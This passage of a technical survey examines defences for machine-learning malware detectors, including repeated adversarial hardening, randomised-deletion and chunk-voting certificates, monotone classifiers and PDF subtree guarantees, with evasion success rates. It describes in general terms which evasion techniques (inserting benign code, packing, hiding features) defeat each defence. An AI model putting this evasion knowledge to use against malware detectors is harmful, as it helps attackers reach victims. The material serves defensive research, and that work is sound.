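Defenders normally deal with ageing by updating their detectors. *REPLICANT* simulated this with active learning, in which analysts label the 400 apps each month about which the detector is least certain, and the detector retrains on them. The paper also proposes a combined method that adds a round of agent training to every update, using the malware collected in that period. The results are averages over three years:

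| Defence | F1 score | Success rate, attacker with full knowledge | Success rate, attacker who sees only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening with every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attacks. They also removed part of the protection a detector had gained from training on altered examples, because the new training data contained none. Training on altered examples at every update kept the protection, and F1 was only 0.8 points lower than with ordinary updates alone.

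The attackers in this experiment used fixed policies from the original training period, so they didn't adapt to the defender's changes. That probably explains why the attacker with full knowledge evaded detectors that had been hardened once just 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the agent in the earlier test of hardened detectors. The experiment shows that the combined method blocks old attacks, but an attacker who trained a new agent after each update would probably evade detection more than 0.6% of the time.

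Attackers can also acquire new transformations. *REPLICANT* hardened detectors using half of its gadgets, then gave the attackers the other half in steps of 10% of the full set. When both sides had the same gadgets, the agent evaded detectors hardened with agent training for 8.7% of malware, and those hardened with greedy hardening for 49.5%. Once the attackers had the full set, these rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%, so nearly all of the protection was gone. Agent training did better at every step, but by the end its lead was only about five percentage points.

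The added gadgets were more pieces of code from benign apps, inserted in the same way as the ones the detectors had trained on, and an attacker can collect more of them from any app store. The hardened detectors had learned to discount particular harmless features rather than harmless additions in general. The experiment also did not let attackers hide incriminating features, which DroidBreaker can do, so it does not show how well the detectors would work against a transformation that removes evidence.

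## Can a detector's robustness be proved without an l_p bound?

The hardened Android detectors lost nearly all their protection once attackers had new pieces of code to insert. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's decision, whether or not the defender has already seen the attack. Its value therefore depends on what that set contains.

For malware, the ideal set is the semantic perturbation space, which contains every file that permitted transformations can reach. Nobody can list all of these files, so researchers choose a set that is easier to describe, such as all files within a certain edit distance. If that set contains the whole space, no functionality-preserving attack can succeed against a certified file. If it contains only part of the space, an attack that produces a file outside the set may still succeed.

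The set can also be larger than necessary. Many files within a given edit distance of a malware program would not run, but *RS-Del* points out that covering them does no harm to the proof. With messages, a set that is too large can force errors. A text that demands a fake parcel fee may be only three words away from a genuine delivery notice. If the certificate covers three word changes, the filter has to give both messages the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Some researchers therefore certify text classifiers only against synonym substitutions, so their certificates don't cover added good words, misspellings or complete rewrites.

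The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and for which the proof covers at least a stated amount of change.

### Voting on copies with random deletions

*RS-Del* derives its certificate from a vote. The method makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random, and classifies every copy with a detector trained on files shortened in the same way. The basic version flags the file if at least half of the copies are classified as malicious. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which image researchers use with random noise instead of deletions.

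Let $p$ be the probability of deleting each byte, and $\mu$ the share of the original file's copies that look malicious. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, a copy loses all the replaced bytes, and it is then identical to a copy of the original with the same positions deleted. The other copies, a share of $1 - p^r$, still contain something the attacker wrote. In the worst case, all of them looked malicious before and look benign now. The malicious share for the altered file is therefore at least $\mu - (1 - p^r)$. Requiring this to be at least one half and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

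$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Inserting a byte at the front of a file shifts every later position, but a copy with the inserted byte deleted is the same as a copy of the original, so the shift doesn't matter.

If $p$ is 0.995, the radius is 138 bytes when every copy looks malicious and 101 bytes when 90% do. A higher $p$ gives a larger radius but leaves less of the file in each copy. At 99.5% deletion, a copy of a 200,000-byte program keeps about 1,000 bytes.

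The experiments in *RS-Del* applied this to MalConv on two collections of Windows programs:

| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | no certificate |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
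| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | no certificate |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

On Sleipnir2, a 99.5% deletion rate gives 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes. Checking every file within 128 edits would take more than $10^{308}$ queries, while the vote takes a few thousand. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence because the method estimates $\mu$ from a sample of copies.

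The median radius of 137 bytes is one byte below the formula's maximum. The vote on a typical file is already almost unanimous, so a better base detector could hardly increase the radius. The detector works surprisingly well given that it sees only half a percent of a file. *RS-Del* suggests one explanation, that these datasets may be easy, with signs of malware that recur throughout a file. VTFeed, which came from two weeks of files submitted to VirusTotal, was harder. The method lost 12 percentage points of accuracy there for a radius of 68 bytes.

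A defender can enlarge the radius for malware by giving up protection for harmless files, since few attackers want a harmless file flagged. When the detector flagged a file if only 5% of its copies looked malicious, the median radius on Sleipnir2 rose to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 for harmless files. Making the base detector stricter about what counts as malicious kept false alarms at 0.5%. At that rate, the voting detector missed about 7% of unaltered malware, compared with 1.8% for ordinary MalConv.

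### How 128 bytes compares with real attacks

Published attacks vary widely in size. *RS-Del* measured the median edit distance of five attacks on 500 malicious files and ran them against both detectors. In these tests the voting detector deleted 97% of the bytes, which limits the radius to 22 bytes. The success rate is the share of originally detected files that evaded detection in at least one of five attempts.

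| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Success against ordinary MalConv | Success against the voting detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Code, moved to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused gaps and the overlay | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Added sections from benign files | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

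A radius of 128 bytes covers the typical size of the first two attacks, but those attacks hardly ever worked. The attack that adds benign sections changes about 16,000 times as many bytes. Outside the radius, the vote may still help, but it can also make a detector easier to evade, as it did with the attack on unused gaps. On VTFeed, the success rate of the benign-section attack rose from 76.2% to 100%.

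*RS-Del* defends the small radius by comparing it with YARA, a widely used tool for writing signature rules. In a sample of files, 83% of rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so a small edit would be enough to evade most of those rules. This is a reasonable argument for studying small edits, but many of the permitted transformations described earlier are large. Appending even a few hundred unused bytes takes a file outside the certificate, and so does packing, which replaces most of the file's visible content.

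The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, so that replacing a long instruction counts as one edit. The median radius at 99.5% deletion is then 137 instructions, each of which may contain several bytes, but deleting by instruction adds little protection against large blocks of new content. *AdaptDel* (2025) builds on the approach with a deletion rate that can adapt to the input. It also mentions a certificate for convolutional networks that needs no random copies, but describes its accuracy and guarantees as much weaker than those of smoothing.

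Random deletion works only for static detectors, because a program with most of its bytes missing normally won't run. It is also slow. Making 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file took about nine seconds in unoptimised code.

### Voting on pieces of the file

Attackers often put their new content in one place, so a certificate can cover much more of it if each part of the file gets its own vote and the votes elsewhere stay the same. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, split a file into consecutive chunks of, for example, 512 bytes. A detector classifies each chunk separately, and the majority decides, with ties counting as malicious. The method uses no random copies, so the certificate is exact.

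Suppose the attacker overwrites one continuous stretch of $s$ bytes in a file with chunks of $c$ bytes. The stretch overlaps at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{s}{c} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks. Each can switch from malicious to benign, which takes one vote from one side and gives it to the other. The decision therefore stands if the malicious chunks outnumber the benign ones by at least $2\Delta$. Inserted content adds new votes but leaves the old ones alone, so a lead of $\Delta$ is enough.

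The rule for insertions works only if the original chunks stay the same. New content in the middle of a file would normally shift everything after it and change every later chunk. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding the headers and each section to a multiple of the chunk size before the vote. Without padding at the end of the file, the last chunk can be partly full, and appended bytes can then flip its vote as well as add new votes, which makes the required lead one vote larger.

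For a file of 100 chunks (51,200 bytes) in which 90 chunks look malicious, the certificate covers any overwritten stretch of up to 19,968 bytes and any inserted block of up to 40,448 bytes. Both limits are far above 128 bytes.

The certified accuracy of MalConv with 512-byte chunks was as follows:

| Size of the change, relative to the original file | One overwritten stretch | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
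| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 97.0% to 96.1%. With AvastConv, another network that reads bytes, it fell from 98.7% to 96.2%. The experiment used only files of up to 1 MB. Larger chunks generally gave weaker certificates, because they leave a small file with very few votes. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, so an attacker who flips the votes of two chunks changes the file's classification.

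The guarantee for inserted content no longer holds once the new content is as large as the file, because the new chunks can then outvote the old ones. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that detection fell sharply with such large additions. Real attacks get this large, as in Košťál and Jureček's tests with added benign sections.

Small changes scattered through a file, such as swapping equivalent instructions throughout a program, can also defeat the vote among chunks. In the example with 100 chunks, changing one byte in each of 41 malicious chunks could turn a lead of 90 to 10 into a defeat of 49 to 51. A guarantee based on random deletion would easily cover those 41 changed bytes. Adding a section also requires a new entry in the section table, so the defender has to count that header edit along with the inserted content.

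In a test on 500 malicious files altered by a combination of several attacks, ordinary MalConv detected 33.0%. The chunk-voting version detected 85.2% and had certificates for 81.6%. Gibert and colleagues report that their method did much better than random deletion, but that comparison is doubtful because they say they deleted 3% of the bytes in each copy, whereas *RS-Del* deleted 97% in its own attack tests. At 3%, the formula gives a certified radius of zero.

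### Scores that cannot fall

The guarantees of both voting methods hold only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can add. A monotone detector needs no such limit, because its score never falls when a feature increases. Gimenez and colleagues prove that this makes a detector robust if the permitted transformations never lower a feature.

The proof takes two lines. Let $f$ be the score, $\tau$ the threshold and $P'$ any program the attacker can make from a detected program $P$:

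$$\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \quad \text{because no permitted transformation lowers a feature}$$

$$f(\varphi(P')) \ge f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \quad \text{because } f \text{ is monotone}$$

The small linear detector from earlier sections is not monotone, because each harmless feature has a weight of −0.4. If the defender sets those weights to zero, the malicious app scores 3.0 no matter how many harmless features the attacker adds. Side effects can't help the attacker either, since any extra feature leaves the score the same or raises it.

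However, the monotone detector cannot count harmless features as evidence that an app is benign. Suppose a legitimate messaging app has both of the features that the malware needs, along with ten harmless ones. The original detector scores it 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0 and lets it through, but the monotone detector scores it 3.0 and flags it. Raising the threshold enough to let this app through would let the malware through as well.

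Gimenez and colleagues measured what a detector loses under the monotone rule, using Windows programs. They chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They then trained boosted trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, with and without the rule. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The last column shows how many samples evaded detection in at least one attack.

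| Features | Boosted trees | AUC | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | ordinary | 92.3% | 1.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotone | 76.2% | 0% |
| EMBER | ordinary | 97.5% | 25.0% |
| EMBER | monotone | 92.7% | 26.5% |
| EMBER, keeping only features that known attacks did not lower | monotone | 86.7% | 0% |

With the hand-picked features, the monotone rule lowered the AUC by 16 percentage points and stopped only the last 1% of the attacks. In return, the defender gets a proof that covers attacks outside the test. A monotone neural network had an even lower AUC of 69.0%.

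Gimenez and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but the AUC sets a limit on what the detector can achieve at any given rate. The curve behind the AUC plots detection against false alarms and never falls, so

$$\text{TPR} \le \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{FPR}}$$

When each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless programs, the monotone one can catch at most 76.6% of malware and the ordinary one at most 92.8%. The real figures could be much lower.

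The features matter as much as the classifier, as the EMBER rows show. EMBER's features include histograms, which record the proportion of each byte value. Adding strings raises some proportions and lowers others, so an attacker can reduce a feature without removing anything, and the first line of the proof fails. With these features, the monotone classifier was no harder to evade than the ordinary one.

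The detector in the last row regains the guarantee against known attacks by dropping every feature that any of them lowered. The researchers identified these features from 1,033 altered programs, so a new kind of attack could still lower one of the features they kept.

### Can a monotone detector be more accurate?

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitably processed features. In principle, requiring monotonicity therefore doesn't reduce the accuracy a robust detector can reach, if the defender finds the right features. The theorem doesn't help much with finding them. For example, the robust detector's own score would work as such a feature, but a defender who had that score would already have the robust detector.

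Their system ERDALT tries to learn the processing from altered programs. If an attacker can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, ERDALT can learn to use the sum of the two functions' counts, which the swap doesn't change, like the combined "money or cash" feature for spam. It reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER's features, and 4.0% of samples evaded it. Gimenez and colleagues call the system only empirically robust because a guarantee would require the training data to contain every change that a transformation can make to the features.

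*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already made malware networks monotone by forbidding negative weights, so that added content could not cancel signs of malware. Gibert and colleagues point out that a network with separate malicious and benign outputs can break this guarantee, because a positive weight on the benign output has the same effect as a negative weight on the malicious one. They say that a model supplied for a malware evasion competition had this fault.

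Another compromise lets harmless features influence the score but limits their total effect. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) divides features by how much they cost an attacker to change. Low-cost features can change the verdict in a borderline case but can't overturn a confident malicious classification. If the linear detector capped the total its harmless features could subtract at 1.0, the malicious app would never score below 2.0. An innocent app that starts at 0.7 could still pass. The defender loses the guarantee for malware that scores below 1.0 but gets fewer false alarms.

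The same work uses monotonicity to make evasion expensive when it can't be prevented. If an account looks less suspicious only when it has more followers, an attacker who wants to exploit that feature has to buy followers.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) claims to avoid most of the loss in accuracy. Its detector, MalSets, turns each feature of a program into several numbers and keeps the highest value in each position. A monotone final stage converts these maxima into a score. New features can raise the maxima but never lower them, so adding harmless features can't reduce the score. The earlier steps can still learn complicated patterns, but any gain in accuracy has to come from better use of the incriminating evidence. According to the paper, MalSets is as robust as earlier monotone detectors and achieves state-of-the-art performance on unaltered samples.

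All of these guarantees for added features fail if the attacker can hide features, as DroidBreaker does on Android. If it could hide both incriminating features in the linear example without breaking the app, the score would fall to −0.5 and the app would pass. Packing a Windows program usually hides most of its imported functions from static analysis, which can lower the value of a feature that Gimenez and colleagues rely on. An attacker with the source code can remove imports directly.

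### Adding and deleting branches of a PDF

For PDF files, a certificate can be based on the document's tree of objects. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures changes by subtrees, where a subtree is one object together with everything below it. Adding a subtree of a thousand objects can then count as one insertion, although it may change many features at once.

The researchers trained a neural network to have a provable guarantee within a limited subtree distance. Their method, which *RS-Del* describes as convex over-approximation, calculates an outer limit on the network's possible outputs for all changes within that distance. Training then adjusts the network until even the worst output within that limit has the correct label. The limit may include outputs that no real change produces, so the check can reject a robust network, but it never approves one that is vulnerable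 to a change within that distance.

The best network had a verified accuracy of 99.68% for insertions and 85.28% for deletions. Its ordinary accuracy was 99.74%, and it wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless files. Its ordinary performance suffered much less than that of the monotone detectors on Windows, though the files and guarantees differ too much for a direct comparison.

Deletions are probably harder because a deleted branch may contain the malicious script. The detector then has to keep flagging a document that no longer contains the evidence of malice and may no longer be harmful. This part of the certificate is therefore stricter than a defense against functionality-preserving attacks needs to be.

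The separate guarantees for insertion and deletion don't cover an attack that does both, such as EvadeML. EvadeML can also keep making changes until it has altered more subtrees than the certificate allows.

### Does a guarantee on vectors cover programs?

The monotone proof starts with programs and shows how each permitted transformation can affect the vector. A proof that starts with the vector has to make this connection separately. If a certificate covers all vectors within an l_2 distance of $R$, it protects a program $z$ only if

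$$\|\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) - \varphi(z)\|_2 < R \quad \text{for every permitted sequence } \mathbf{T}$$

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, propose a certificate of this type against metamorphic engines, tools that rewrite a program's code while keeping its behaviour. Their detector reads 2,381 EMBER features, divided into groups of about 50. It makes 50 copies of a program's vector, sets 20% of the groups in each copy to zero, and adds random noise to 10% of the remaining features. Then the copies vote. From the result, the method calculates a cautious lower estimate $p_{\text{lower}}$ of the winning side's true share, and the radius

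$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies look malicious and $\sigma$ is 0.3. The lower estimate is about 0.78, which gives a radius of about 0.23.

With 50 copies and the same noise, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of no more than about 0.3, which is a very small distance between programs. EMBER's features include the file's size in bytes, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling. If the features keep their original units, appending a single unused byte changes the size feature by 1 and takes the program outside the certified region. Adding one section or import also changes a count by at least 1.

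Giri and colleagues nevertheless claim that no change made by the metamorphic engine can alter the classification. Their proof does not support this, because it does not limit how far the engine can move a vector. They report that most altered programs had vectors with a cosine similarity above 99% to the originals, but cosine similarity compares only directions. The vectors (1,000,000, 3) and (1,001,000, 3) have a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1, yet they are 1,000 apart.

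The radius may be wrong even for vectors. The formula comes from a theorem about adding normally distributed noise to every feature, but this method adds no noise to most features. Suppose a base detector flags a program only if one feature is at most 0.1, and the feature is 0 in some malware. The method adds noise to this feature in just 8% of copies, so about 97% of copies look malicious, and the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. If an attacker raises the feature to 0.15, it exceeds 0.1 in every copy where the method neither adds noise to it nor sets it to zero. Only about 23% of copies still look malicious, so the program passes even though the change is well within the supposed radius.

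The experiments don't fill this gap. When Giri and colleagues ran the metamorphic engine on malware from their test set, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the altered programs and the voting detector caught 99.86%, so the engine was a very weak attack on both. A large difference appeared only after the researchers also added noise directly to the feature vectors. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary detector caught 84.1% and the voting detector caught 99.6%. This noise resembles the changes that the voting detector had trained on, and the researchers did not show that any working program could have the resulting vectors.
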